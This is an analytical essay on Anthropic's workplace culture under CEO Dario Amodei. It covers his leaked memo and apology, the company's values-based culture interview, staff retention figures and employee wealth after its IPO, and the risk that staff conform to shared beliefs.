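Amodei apologised for the memo's tone the next day in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that the memo didn't reflect his "careful or considered views", that it was six days old and out of date, and that Anthropic hadn't leaked it. The New York Sun's *Anthropic CEO Apologizes to Administration Over Leaked Memo* reports that he also thought he was wrong to write such a "casual" memo, though casual writing is part of what makes his Slack channel work.

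Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that this leak put Anthropic's negotiations with the Pentagon in jeopardy. Hegseth had announced the Pentagon's original decision five days earlier, so the leak can't have caused it, but Amodei was still trying to limit the consequences. Calling OpenAI's staff gullible was unkind, and it was bad strategy because it offended people who had been on his side. *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff ‘gullible’* (Nolan, 2026) describes critics pointing out that many OpenAI employees had signed open letters supporting Anthropic's position on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

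Part of what he wrote about the deal held up. OpenAI soon admitted that the agreement had looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and added further restrictions. *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) reports that an internal OpenAI memo also appeared on social media that week, while the company was working to add explicit bans on domestic surveillance of Americans. Amodei could have told his staff that OpenAI's contract offered weak protection and explained why, and he would have had nothing to apologise for if the message had leaked.

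The apology raises a question about his claim to be "very honest" with employees. Either the memo was a heated first reaction, sent to more than 2,000 people when they badly needed a reliable account, or it gave his considered views and the apology was itself corpo speak. The truth is probably somewhere in between, since he apologised mainly for the tone and didn't retract any particular accusation. His low opinion of Altman was already known at Anthropic, where, according to 凤凰网, some people joked that he had "Sama derangement syndrome", after Altman's online name.

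Amodei told Patel that he could be "entirely unfiltered" with a trusted staff, in an interview published two weeks before he wrote the memo. Honesty means telling people what he believes, including things that embarrass him. Being unfiltered also means telling them what he feels at the time, which he may not believe a week later. The Gulf message shows that he can be honest without being unfiltered, and nearly all the benefits he claims for plain speech come from honesty.

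### How likely a leak is

A company's size affects the chance of a leak even if its employees remain equally trustworthy. Suppose that each person who reads a message leaks it with probability *p*, and that each decides independently of the others. With *n* readers, the probability that at least one of them leaks it is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If *p* is 1 in 5,000, which would make the staff very discreet, a message to 300 people has about a 6% chance of leaking. The chance rises to 39% at 2,500 people, Anthropic's size in February 2026, and to 65% at the 5,300 it employed in September. To bring it back to 6% with 5,300 readers, each person could leak only about once in 88,000 messages. Careful hiring can help, but it is hard to believe that any interview could find people 18 times as discreet as an already discreet staff.

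The 1 in 5,000 figure is invented, and it is almost certainly too high for an ordinary message. If it were right, about ten of the 26 talks Amodei gives each year would leak with a staff of 2,500, and far fewer seem to have become public. Most of what he tells employees presumably wouldn't interest a journalist.

It is also unrealistic to assume that employees leak independently of one another. They read the same words on the same day, so a message that tempts one of them to leak it will probably tempt others too. Suppose instead that nine messages out of ten never leak, and that each reader has a 1 in 500 chance of leaking the tenth. The average reader is as discreet as before, but all the risk now comes from a few tempting messages.

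| Readers | Chance of a leak if all messages are alike | Chance of a leak for the explosive one in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 6% | 45% |
| 2,500 | 39% | 99% |
| 5,300 | 65% | almost 100% |

This second version fits the record better. The memo about OpenAI reached the press in five days, while the 2022 memo, which went to a much smaller staff, came to light only years later, through a court case. Trust in employees could not have prevented the second disclosure, because a court can make a company hand over documents that nobody wanted to leak.

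Growth therefore doesn't force Amodei to give up plain speech. He can still tell 5,300 people that a model is late or that an investor is unsavoury, within the limits securities rules now set on sharing inside information. Sometimes such a message will leak and briefly embarrass Anthropic. But he should assume that anything as inflammatory as the February memo will be in the newspapers within a week, so he would do well to show it to a colleague, or leave it overnight, before posting it.

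## Hiring people who share the mission

Amodei told Patel that his candour depends on hiring people the company trusts. An employee who already suspects the leadership will take "this model is late" as proof of incompetence, and may use it against another team or pass it to a journalist. If enough employees react that way, a sensible chief executive will start withholding information from staff.

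A company can get staff who share its values by hiring people who already hold them (selection) or by teaching them to people after they join (socialisation). Anthropic's culture interview, which tests a candidate's values and motives rather than skill, is selection. Amodei's fortnightly talk is mostly socialisation.

New employees learn much of a company's culture without anyone planning it. In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, Vendrov (2026) recalls the company surprising its staff one evening with a sushi chef. The next day a co-founder wrote on Slack that this set the wrong tone and that he would have preferred rice and beans. Vendrov was writing from memory about 2022 and 2023, and he gives only the gist of what people said. But anyone who had just joined would have learned something about the founders' attitude to luxury that they hadn't learned in interviews.

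Both methods seem to work. In *Matching People and Organizations* (1991), the organisational psychologist Jennifer Chatman followed 171 new auditors at eight large American accounting firms and compared their values with those of their employers. Recruits whose values matched the firm's on arrival settled in faster. Those who went through more socialisation, such as time with mentors and at company events, came to match the firm's values better. Recruits whose values matched most closely were more satisfied and stayed longer.

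Fast growth makes careful hiring more important, because each experienced employee has more newcomers to teach. It also means that newcomers help choose whom to hire. Nick Lewis, who ran recruiting for Anthropic's sales and marketing jobs, told the venture capital firm SignalFire in *What startups can learn from Anthropic's 80% talent retention rate* (2025) that interviewers needed at least 30 days at the company and had to complete training in several stages. Someone who has been there for a month is still learning the culture, even if the training is excellent.

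### The culture interview

Every candidate has a culture interview, whatever the job. Lewis said Anthropic was comfortable turning away even top candidates who didn't connect with its mission. It could be selective because, by SignalFire's figures, 88% of the people it offered technical jobs accepted.

Axios published the most detailed account of the interview on 24 August 2026, drawing on applicants and former employees. An employee nominated for the task conducts the interview, using suggested questions rather than a full script. Candidates are asked to describe a moral quandary they have faced and how they handled it. One applicant also recalled being asked how they would feel if Anthropic abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares fell to zero. Others remembered a milder question about safety decisions that might reduce revenue, perhaps because interviewers don't follow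 a full script.

Anthropic's careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, mentions neither question and doesn't use the term "culture interview". It says that interviewers will ask technical candidates what motivates them and other candidates what draws them to the work. It also lists seven values, including "Put the mission first", so candidates can work out fairly easily what the interviewer hopes to hear.

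At many companies this kind of interview is a quick check that the candidate can get along with people. Anthropic's is more searching. Some candidates told Bloomberg it felt like therapy, because the interviewer kept asking how they felt about decisions they had made. A recruiter told one engineer that only a small percentage of applicants get through it unscathed, according to The Information. The same engineer said recruiters often ask a candidate's former colleagues and friends about the candidate's character.

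The moral-quandary question is probably the better of the two that Axios describes. Candidates answer it with something that happened, so the interviewer can press for details, and a former colleague might remember the episode differently. For the share-price question, candidates have to predict how they would feel about losing shares they don't yet own. That question would be much harder for existing employees, whose average stake was worth more than $40 million at the IPO price (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why*).

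The share-price question could also put honest candidates at a disadvantage. One candidate wrote on Blind, an anonymous workplace forum, that they had told the interviewer they would not be happy if the stock went to zero, and that they wanted to do good and stay ethical while building a business that could last. The interviewer "didn't seem to like that answer". This is one anonymous person's impression, and Axios doesn't report whether they got the job. But most people would be unhappy to lose a fortune, including many who thought the decision behind the loss was right. Anthropic needs employees who would help carry out such a decision, even if they were unhappy about it. An interviewer who marks candidates down for admitting this will favour people who say what the company wants to hear.

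### When the share-price question began

Two former employees told Axios that the share-price question didn't use to be part of the process. Posts on Blind indicate that candidates were asked it in 2025. Daniela Amodei has said that Anthropic has had a culture interview "since day one", in a video accompanying Bain Capital Ventures' *Anthropic’s Daniela Amodei on How To Maintain Your Startup’s Culture in Hypergrowth* (2024).

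These accounts can all be true. Daniela was talking about the interview as a whole, and Anthropic could have added the share-price question later. The two former employees may have left before then, or may have known interviewers who never asked it.

The press coverage made the question look newer than it probably was. A day after the Axios story, Fore (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* that Anthropic was "now" asking it, which suggests a reaction to the coming listing. If the Blind posts are accurate, interviewers were using it at least ten months before the shares began trading, so it wasn't a late response to the IPO. They could still have had a future listing in mind.

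Anthropic was also testing people's attitude to money much earlier. When Vendrov was about to join in 2022, a recruiter asked whether he would like to pledge two-thirds of his equity to charity, adding that all the co-founders had done so. He couldn't tell whether the job offer depended on his answer, and he said yes. A pledge like this is stronger evidence of someone's motives than an answer about how they would feel in a hypothetical situation, provided that people keep it. Economists call it a costly signal because giving away that much equity is harder for people who joined for the money.

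### Amodei's worry about motives

Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* reported in one sentence, citing an unnamed source, that Amodei worries about newcomers joining for the money. Axios repeated the point in its August story on the interview, again citing one unnamed source, possibly the same person. Amodei didn't say it publicly, and nobody has published his words, so it's unclear whether he was describing a serious problem or making a passing remark.

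People online mostly laughed. "Local man discovers economy" was one popular reply, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic pays AI's biggest salaries*. The engineer Gergely Orosz objected, more convincingly, that Anthropic reportedly pays more than any other AI lab, so it has little reason to be surprised when people come for the pay.

Amodei can reasonably worry about how high pay changes the applicant pool, even though Orosz is right that Anthropic helped create the problem. The company has to pay well to hire people its competitors also want, including those who care most about safety. But high pay also attracts many more applicants, and most of the additional ones presumably care less about the mission than the people who applied when the company was small and obscure.

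Employees also don't divide neatly into those who come for the money and those who come for the mission. Even in 2022 the staff had mixed motives. Vendrov remembers someone saying at lunch that they were all there because they worried about existential risk (threats to humanity's survival). A teammate replied that some of them just thought the technology was cool and wanted to build things with it. After an awkward pause, the conversation moved on. Most employees probably have several reasons for being there, and Anthropic cares about which one they put first when those reasons conflict.

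### How much an interview can filter

Suppose, for simplicity, that every applicant is either mission-driven or not. An interview passes a fraction *a* of the mission-driven applicants and a fraction *b* of the others. If a share *s* of all applicants are mission-driven, their share among those who pass is

*s* × *a* / (*s* × *a* + (1 − *s*) × *b*).

Say 90% of mission-driven applicants pass the interview, and 60% of the others do. If half of 1,000 applicants are mission-driven, 450 of them pass along with 300 others, so 60% of those who pass are mission-driven. If only a fifth of the applicants are mission-driven, 180 of them pass along with 480 others, and the share drops to 27%, even though the interviewers are equally good in both cases.

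Anthropic might not notice this from its own records. The overall pass rate in the example falls from 75% to 66%, so the interview would seem to be getting harder even though the people who passed cared less about the mission.

The real interview is probably much stricter than this, if few applicants pass it. But strictness alone doesn't help, because the result depends on the ratio of *a* to *b*, which is how much more likely a mission-driven applicant is to pass than anyone else. The table uses invented pass rates and assumes that one applicant in five is mission-driven.

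| Interview | Mission-driven applicants who pass | Others who pass | Mission-driven share of those who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 90% | 60% | 27% |
| Strict, but no better at telling people apart | 30% | 20% | 27% |
| Strict and good at telling people apart | 30% | 5% | 60% |
| The same interview after coaching helps the others | 30% | 10% | 43% |

Even with the good interview, a company turns away 70% of the mission-driven applicants. A company that gets many applications can tolerate that loss better than a small one can. But the people it rejects may include some of those it most wants, such as someone who cares a great deal about AI risk but is bad at talking about feelings with a stranger.

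An interview can also change who applies. Daniela Amodei said that Anthropic's interview helps to tell candidates what kind of company it is. A person who learns that their employer might one day give up its business for safety can decide to work somewhere else, which would raise *s* before anyone has judged an answer. This is an advantage of the share-price question, although the prospect of very valuable shares works against it.

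### Coached candidates

The last row of the table shows why coaching matters. Coaching that raises the other applicants' pass rate from 5% to 10% doubles the number who pass, and the mission-driven share falls from 60% to 43%. The more of these applicants the interview had been rejecting, the more damage a small improvement in their answers can do.

Applicants have a strong incentive to pay for help. Bloomberg reported average spending of $4,600 on private coaching, which can include lists of likely questions and mock interviews. Aline Lerner, whose company Interviewing.io sells interview preparation, gave Bloomberg the example of a candidate who spends a few thousand dollars and gains $200,000 in salary. With that gain, $4,600 of coaching would, on average, pay for itself within a year if it raised the chance of getting the job by 2.3 percentage points. Lerner has an interest in making coaching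 sound worthwhile, but it would still be worth the money if the gain were much smaller.

Coaching weakens a test of values more than a test of skill. A candidate who practises programming for a month becomes a better programmer, which benefits the employer, but one who practises talking about moral dilemmas may only get better at talking about them.

Anthropic tries to avoid rehearsed answers by looking for people who think for themselves, but the interview-preparation company IGotAnOffer warns candidates against echoing Anthropic's statements and tells them to show a healthy degree of scepticism about its mission. Thoughtful criticism of Anthropic in an interview may therefore come from independent thinking or from coaching.

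Anthropic's *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process* also invites candidates to prepare for interviews with Claude, its chatbot, while asking them to be themselves and present their own experience. This is fairer than leaving good preparation to people who can spend $4,600 on it, and a ban would be impossible to enforce. But it also lets everyone rehearse as often as they like, including people who don't care about the mission.

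Coaching can also help a sincere but nervous candidate explain what they believe, and if it raises *a* as much as *b*, the test gets no worse. It probably does more for candidates who don't share the mission, because they have to learn what to say as well as how to say it. Checks with former colleagues are harder to prepare for, but they favour people who already know others in the field, and friends rarely volunteer bad news.

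### What research says about cultural fit

Employers use "cultural fit" to mean either that a candidate shares the company's values or that the interviewer would enjoy spending time with them, and the two are easy to confuse. In the Bain video, Daniela Amodei warned against hiring for the second, and described hiring on "vibes" as liking someone because they are "sort of like me". She advised companies to write down the qualities they want, decide how to assess them, and be as objective as possible.

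Her warning fits what the sociologist Lauren Rivera found in *Hiring as Cultural Matching* (2012). Rivera interviewed 120 people involved in hiring at elite American law firms, investment banks and consultancies, and observed one firm's recruiting from the inside. More than half of the people she interviewed ranked cultural fit as the most important criterion in a job interview. They often took fit to mean that the candidate had hobbies, experiences and manners like their own, and this similarity could outweigh differences in ability.

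A fixed set of questions with agreed scoring leaves less room for such preferences. Paul Sackett and colleagues reviewed decades of studies of hiring methods in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (2022). Scores from structured interviews had an average correlation of 0.42 with later job performance, compared with 0.19 for unstructured ones, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Anthropic's culture interview falls somewhere between the two, because its questions are suggested but not scripted. But those studies measured job performance, and nobody seems to have tested whether any interview can predict who would put a mission ahead of money years later.

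Real agreement on values seems to make people happier at work. In *Consequences of Individuals' Fit at Work* (2005), Amy Kristof-Brown and colleagues combined earlier studies and found that the match between a person and an organisation correlated at 0.44 with job satisfaction and 0.51 with commitment to the organisation, but only 0.07 with overall job performance. Amodei wants employees who cooperate and stay loyal to a purpose, and he may get them, but these results give him little reason to expect them to be better engineers.

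The drawback is that people who share values often share opinions too, including mistaken ones. In *Is the Pain Worth the Gain?* (2009), Katherine Phillips and colleagues tested how adding an outsider affects a group. They asked groups of three members of the same fraternity or sorority to solve a murder mystery, then added a fourth person partway through. The groups named the right suspect 60% of the time when the newcomer came from a different house, compared with 29% when the newcomer came from the same one. But the groups with an outsider felt less confident and thought they had worked together less well. Students solving a puzzle for less than an hour are very different from engineers training an AI model, but the result suggests that how well a team gets along is an unreliable guide to how well it performs.

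Anthropic has some protection against hiring only people who think alike. About half its technical staff had no machine learning experience before they joined, according to its careers page, and the company says it wants candidates who push back. But people from many fields can still agree that powerful AI is near and that a careful company should build it. An applicant who thinks the danger is exaggerated, or that no company should build such systems, could raise a useful objection but would have trouble getting hired.

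It is hard to say where Anthropic draws the line between a value and an opinion. Republic World's *‘Support Open Source, Get Rejected?’ Anthropic Hiring Sparks ‘Culture Bias’ Row Online* covers an old forum post that resurfaced in 2026. In it, an applicant linked their rejection to their support for open-source AI (models that anyone can download and modify). Nobody has verified the story, and rejected candidates often don't know why they were turned down. If the story were true, Anthropic would have rejected someone for disagreeing about how to make AI safe, a question it should want its staff to argue about.

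### The message to rival employers

Amodei also tries to use hiring to change other companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, he writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates and that many came because of one of its responsible practices. When such a candidate accepts, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that the practice was the reason.

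Amodei has been doing this for years. At a conference in 2024, he said he asked new hires to list their reasons in a document and send it to the competitor. After five of these, he said, the competitor "gets really sick of it" and soon has a team doing the same thing, Fore reports.

Amodei hopes to produce a race to the top, in which good safety practice at one company pushes others to copy it. One of the main ways is for candidates to tell the employers they turn down that they chose Anthropic for its safety practices. Employers often get only a polite excuse, but if five engineers in a row mention the same safety practice, an employer can weigh adopting it against losing a sixth. The engineers are also more persuasive than Anthropic would be if it criticized the employer itself, because the employer wanted to hire them.

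Amodei claims that other companies become much more interested in X "almost without fail". He is describing his own success, and when he explains the method he doesn't name a practice or a company that copied one. Rivals also hear about safety from their own employees, customers and governments, so it would be difficult to show that the messages made the difference. Still, they take little effort to send, and a company struggling to hire probably wouldn't ignore them completely.

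Selecting for mission also works against the race to the top, because safety-minded engineers who join Anthropic can't argue for safety inside OpenAI, Google or Meta. A single message explaining why an engineer went elsewhere is a weak substitute for years of arguing from within. Hiring this way helps the industry as a whole only if Anthropic's example and these messages do more good than the same people would have done at its competitors.

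The method also depends on why people really join. A rival that keeps hearing that people choose Anthropic for its safety practices has a reason to improve its own. If most new hires came for the shares, a rival that was told the truth would raise its pay instead.

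## Pay, shares and staying

In the summer of 2025, Meta tried to hire its rivals' AI researchers mainly with money. Some reportedly got offers of $100 million, and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, often made the offers himself (OODAloop). Amodei refused to raise anyone's pay in response. He said on the Big Technology Podcast that he had talked to plenty of employees who turned Meta down, including some who "wouldn't even talk to Mark Zuckerberg" (Burleigh, 2025, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says his employees are refusing Zuckerberg’s $100 million*).

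Anthropic assigns each new hire a level and doesn't negotiate it. Amodei thinks negotiating would be unfair and wants pay to follow a system. Matching Meta's offers one by one would have broken that system, because the people Meta happened to approach would have earned far more than colleagues doing the same work.

Amodei said that if Zuckerberg throws a dart at a board and happens to hit one engineer's name, that engineer shouldn't earn ten times as much as an equally skilled colleague at the next desk. He also thought that panicking and treating people unfairly would do more damage to the company than losing some of them. This fits his wider view of culture, since employees who believe that everyone is there for the right reason will find it harder to keep believing it if some of them get huge raises for threatening to leave.

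Favouritism can still affect pay under this system, because somebody has to choose each person's level. Anthropic could also lose a researcher it can't replace if it applies the rule strictly. Amodei ruled out responding to a rival's offer by raising one person's pay, but he can still raise pay for that person's whole level.

He called the episode "a unifying moment for the company", which is hard to check from outside. Sam Altman similarly said that none of OpenAI's best people had so far accepted Meta's offers. Chief executives tend to say such things when a competitor is recruiting their staff. *AI Giant With Highest Staff Retention Rate Is Not Google or Meta* (Jackson, 2025) reports that at least seven OpenAI employees joined Meta, as did at least two Anthropic engineers, Joel Pobar and Anton Bakhtin. OpenAI was much larger, so the difference doesn't prove much.

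### Why Anthropic could afford to refuse

A company whose shares are rising quickly has less need to match a rival's offer, because the shares most of its employees are still earning are gaining value. Under the usual arrangement, called vesting, employees earn their shares gradually and lose the unearned part if they leave.

Suppose an engineer joins with $1 million in shares that vest evenly over four years, and the price then rises tenfold. After two years, half the shares have vested and the other half are worth $5 million. The engineer would give up that $5 million by leaving, so a rival has to offer at least that much for the move to make financial sense, even though the engineer's company hasn't negotiated anything.

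Anthropic's shares did much better than that. Investors valued the company at $61.5 billion when Amodei turned down the idea of matching Meta. Private valuations normally count stock options, and counting them at the IPO price gives about $1.5 trillion, 24 times as much. An individual's holding grew by less because Anthropic issued new shares in between. If that took away a third of the gain, an employee who held $6 million in shares in mid-2025 had about $100 million by the IPO, and did as well by staying as they would have by joining Meta.

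Nobody could have been sure of this in 2025. Meta's offer was much safer than a stake in a young company that might fail, so turning it down took either belief in the mission or a lot of confidence in the shares. Still, the refusal would be better evidence of a strong culture if Anthropic's value had stayed flat.

A rising share price also creates large differences between people at the same level. Cameron reports that employees' outstanding options let them buy shares at an average of $2.91. An employee with options on $1 million of stock at that price had gained about $27.5 million at the IPO price of $83. A colleague who joined later and got options on $1 million of stock at, say, $60 had gained about $380,000. That is a gap of more than 70 times, compared with the tenfold gap in Amodei's example.

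Amodei could reply that early employees took more risk and that no manager chose who would gain the most. That is a reasonable defence, but it means his principle is to apply the same rules to everyone, not to give equal pay for equal work. An engineer who joined in 2026 might accept this and still resent a colleague who made more by joining earlier.

### How many people stay

The best-known retention figures come from SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that tracks careers through public LinkedIn profiles. Among people who had joined at least two years earlier, 80% of Anthropic's hires were still there at the end of their second year, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta.

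These figures describe a much earlier Anthropic. Jackson gives the hiring period as 2021 to early 2023, and Anthropic seems to have had only about 85 employees at the start of 2023. The 80% figure is therefore probably based on 100 to 150 people, no more than about 3% of the staff in September 2026. In a group that small, Anthropic's two-point lead over DeepMind amounts to two or three people, so it means very little. The gap with OpenAI is probably too wide to be chance.

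Some press reports described the measure wrongly. Both Burleigh and Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*, wrote that Anthropic had kept 80% of the employees it hired over the last two years. That group would include people who had joined a month earlier and hardly had time to quit.

The companies are also hard to compare. SignalFire counted all of Meta, because LinkedIn doesn't list its AI division separately, so Meta's 64% includes people who sell advertising. Nolan reports that DeepMind bars some researchers by contract from joining a rival for six to twelve months after they leave, on full pay, which may discourage them from leaving. LinkedIn profiles can also be wrong or out of date, since people write their own.

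SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. For DeepMind, the ratio was nearly 11 to 1. If these ratios compare numbers of people, differences in company size explain part of the imbalance. For example, if 2% of a company's 1,000 engineers leave for a rival and 2% of the rival's 200 engineers move the other way, the ratio is 5 to 1 even though engineers at both companies are equally likely to switch. SignalFire expected some of the imbalance because Anthropic was "the hot new startup" and DeepMind had a larger, longer-serving team.

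Anthropic's lead in retention was over other AI companies. SignalFire's *Code, culture, and competitive edge* (2025), a report on engineers across the technology industry, found that Google, Netflix, Apple, Microsoft and Amazon were the best at keeping them. Few people would describe all five as mission-driven.

Less evidence is available for 2026. SignalFire (2026) gave no retention rates for individual companies in its next annual report, but found that the leading AI labs increasingly resembled big technology firms in how they divide up their staff. In June, Gergely Orosz (2026) reported in *State of the software engineering job market in 2026, part 2*, again using SignalFire's data, that Anthropic still had the highest two-year retention of any AI lab.

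Even an up-to-date figure would leave out more than four-fifths of the current staff, because nobody who joined after December 2024 can have completed two years by December 2026. These newer employees are the ones Amodei reportedly worries about.

### Why they stay

In an article written with Anthropic recruiter Nick Lewis, SignalFire says that most employees stay because they believe in what they are building. Anthropic helped with the article, so it is hardly neutral, but the claim may be true. However, several other explanations would also fit the 80% retention rate.

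Employees count as retained whatever their reason for staying. An engineer might stay to help the world survive AI, because the work is interesting, because they expect the shares to keep rising, or because they are waiting for a grant to vest. Amodei has named both the mission and equity as reasons people stay. Top researchers also say they care a lot about access to computing power, influence over what gets built and freedom to choose their technical approach, according to Axios, and Anthropic can offer all of these.

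Amodei said Meta's recruiting campaign was "trying to buy something that cannot be bought", meaning alignment with the company's mission, and he doubted that it was getting the most enthusiastic people. A year later, Axios reported that several of Meta's prized recruits had quickly left, some of them for OpenAI. Four co-founders of Thinking Machines Lab, a well-funded AI startup, also left within a year, even though founders usually own large stakes. These cases support Amodei's view that high pay can't guarantee loyalty, but they don't show that a mission can.

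A strong mission can also make people leave. Jan Leike, a well-known safety researcher, moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2024 and accused OpenAI of putting "shiny products" ahead of safety. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) reports that a researcher quit Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that the leading labs are "gambling with our lives". Judged by retention statistics, this resignation reflects as badly on Anthropic's culture as one for higher pay. But a company that hires people for their principles should expect a few to leave because of them, and it might be a bad sign if none ever did.

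### What the IPO made employees worth

At the IPO price of $83 a share, the average Anthropic employee had a stake of about $44 million. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) gives the calculation. The final prospectus listed about 1.77 billion shares under employee options and 1.03 billion restricted stock units, which are promises to deliver shares once they vest. Together they were worth $232.5 billion, or $43.9 million for each of 5,300 employees.

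That calculation is rough. Employees have to pay $2.91 a share to use their options, which lowers the average to about $42.9 million, and taxes will reduce it by far more. The total includes awards that haven't vested and possibly some that belong to former employees, but leaves out any shares that staff already own outright.

The average is also a poor guide to what a typical employee holds, because early employees hold so much of the total. Fore gives an estimate of 598 employees, not counting the founders, with more than $100 million each at the IPO price. Another Fore report, *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth over $40 million* (2026), gives a more cautious "at least 400". Cameron cites estimates that nearly everyone had more than $1 million and that up to 2,800 people had more than $10 million.

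If those 2,800 all still work at Anthropic, they make up 53% of the staff. The median employee would then have a little over $10 million, about a quarter of the average. The table shows one possible distribution. Its group sizes follow the estimates above, but the average stakes are invented to match the known total.

| Stake at $83 a share | Employees | Assumed average | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
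| More than $100 million | 600 | $240 million | $144 billion |
| $10 million to $100 million | 2,200 | $35 million | $77 billion |
| Less than $10 million | 2,500 | $5 million | $12.5 billion |

In this example, 11% of the employees hold more than 60% of the wealth. Someone in the bottom group is rich by almost any standard but has only an eighth of the average reported in the headlines. So early retirement will tempt some employees much more than others, and the most tempted will mostly be early hires, who know the culture best.

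The wealth is also unstable. Anthropic's shares closed at $81.91 on 24 November, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026), and had reached $118.86 by 3 December. By EconoTimes' method, the average stake rose from about $43 million to $63 million in those nine days, and it could fall just as fast.

### When they can sell

Anthropic's employees could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day of trading, and they can sell another 35% after the company reports its 2026 results, Fore writes. Those results will presumably come early in 2027. Someone with $10 million in vested shares could raise $1 million at once and $3.5 million a few months later, before tax. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) warns that billions of insiders' shares are still locked up and could push the price down over the next year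 as their owners become free to sell.

Employees can leave during a lockup and keep their vested shares, even though they can't sell them yet. The second sale date still matters because many employees will then, for the first time, have enough cash to stop working. Until then, someone who wants to leave may stay only because they don't have that money yet.

The timing of departures could help separate the explanations. A wave of resignations soon after the sale date would suggest that many people had been waiting for their money. If they were waiting for their shares to vest, they would leave one by one as their grants ran out, on dates that depend on when they joined. People who stay for the mission should be most likely to leave after a decision they think betrays it, whatever the share price. The most informative group will be the roughly 600 employees with more than $100 million, many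 of whom have probably earned most of their shares. If nearly all of them are still there at the end of 2027, money will be a poor explanation of why they stay.

Even then, it would be hard to tell devotion to the mission from enjoyment of the work, because either could lead a very rich employee to stay. Some of the most committed employees might also leave once they can sell their shares, to fund or run their own safety organisations. And if Anthropic hands out large new grants in 2027, employees will again have a financial reason to stay while those grants vest.

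Selling shares is much weaker evidence than resigning. An employee whose salary and savings both depend on one company has good reason to sell some stock, however much they believe in the mission. The Information's *Cerebras’ Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees* reports that shares in Cerebras, an AI chip maker that went public about six months before Anthropic, have since fallen sharply, which hurt the employees who kept theirs.

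### Giving it away

Anthropic's seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Fore estimates that each stake is worth about $19.9 billion at the IPO price, which makes the pledges worth roughly $111 billion in total. In his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei warned of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society" and argued that people at the front of the AI boom should be willing to give away both their wealth and their power.

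The pledge would still leave each founder with about $4 billion, so it won't affect how they live. But most billionaires promise far less, and the pledge supports Amodei's claim that he isn't doing this for the money. The founders have sold little of their stock so far; Novaknown reports that each sold about $280 million in the IPO, or 1.4% of what they owned. Now that the shares trade publicly, outsiders can begin to judge the pledge by what the founders give.

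Amodei wrote in the same essay, published in January 2026, that employees had also individually promised to donate shares worth billions of dollars and that the company had committed to matching their donations. Vendrov's story about the recruiter who asked for a pledge of two-thirds suggests that giving was part of the culture when the company was small. Nearly everyone who joined that early is now rich enough to keep such a promise comfortably, but a newcomer with a smaller stake and a San Francisco mortgage would find it harder.

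Donations can help show why people stay. Someone who has transferred half their shares to charity personally gains only half as much when the share price rises, so their decision to stay is better evidence that they believe in the mission. Donation matching slightly weakens this evidence, because it increases the amount charity receives from each gift.

But employees who make a pledge still have reason to care about the share price. One who plans to spend $20 million on preventing malaria has as much reason to want the shares to rise as a greedy colleague does, and may find it just as hard to support a safety decision that would make them fall.

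## Shared belief and pressure to conform

Even employees who care nothing about the share price may keep quiet about their objections to a decision because everyone around them seems to agree with it.

Employees share a purpose if they want the company to achieve the same thing, and they share opinions if they agree on questions such as how soon very powerful AI will arrive or whether OpenAI deserves their trust. Conforming means hiding a disagreement to fit in or stay out of trouble. Amodei says that Anthropic's staff share a purpose and debate how to achieve it. His critics think the staff also share too many opinions, or that some of them are conforming.

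A company could measure conformity by asking its staff a question twice, once anonymously and once under their own names. Suppose the leaders want to release a model on schedule, and the question is whether to delay it. The table uses invented numbers.

| What is happening | Want a delay, answering anonymously | Want a delay, answering by name |
|---|---|---|
| Real agreement | 4% | 4% |
| Open disagreement | 30% | 28% |
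| Conformity | 30% | 4% |

A visitor would hear as few objections in the first case as in the last. Even this test would miss a mistake that everyone sincerely believes. Anthropic doesn't seem to have published any such comparison, so outsiders have to rely on what people say about working there.

### A belief about power

For its November 2026 article, the Washington Post interviewed more than a dozen people familiar with Anthropic's ethos, including several current and former employees. In the passages that Slashdot quotes, the Post reports that people inside the company treat several beliefs as obvious, including that AI will inevitably supersede humans, that the United States must limit China's AI development, and that Claude might be conscious. Someone could reject all three and still believe in the mission, so the shared beliefs extend beyond a shared purpose.

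The Post traces the beliefs to Amodei's essays, memos and talks. He has probably persuaded some employees, but many must have believed much of this already, or they wouldn't have applied.

One former employee, who left in 2026, described a belief that Anthropic will gain great power and that "because we're doing it responsibly, it's responsible to acquire more power". Spelled out, the reasoning seems to be:

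- Somebody is going to build extremely powerful AI.
- Whoever leads will have great influence over everyone else's future.
- Anthropic is more careful than its rivals.
- So it is better for Anthropic to have that influence than to leave it to them.

The argument has some merit. A good hospital that wants to take patients from a worse one reasons in much the same way, but outsiders can compare the two hospitals' death rates. Nobody can yet compare how two AI companies would use power they don't have, so the third step depends heavily on Anthropic's opinion of itself and its competitors. The conclusion also leaves out the possibility that adding a company to the race speeds up all of them.

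Some outsiders think the belief makes Anthropic harder to restrain. Thompson (2026), in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, argues that the company's faith in its own commitment to safety gives it licence to favour its business aggressively and even to challenge the US government. The venture capitalist Bill Gurley similarly told The Information in a text message that people with a "virtuous" mission can "rationalize all types of behaviors", as quoted in its profile of Amodei, *How Dario Amodei Spread Anthropic's Religion and Stirred Up Silicon Valley* (Weinberg, Palazzolo and Efrati, 2026).

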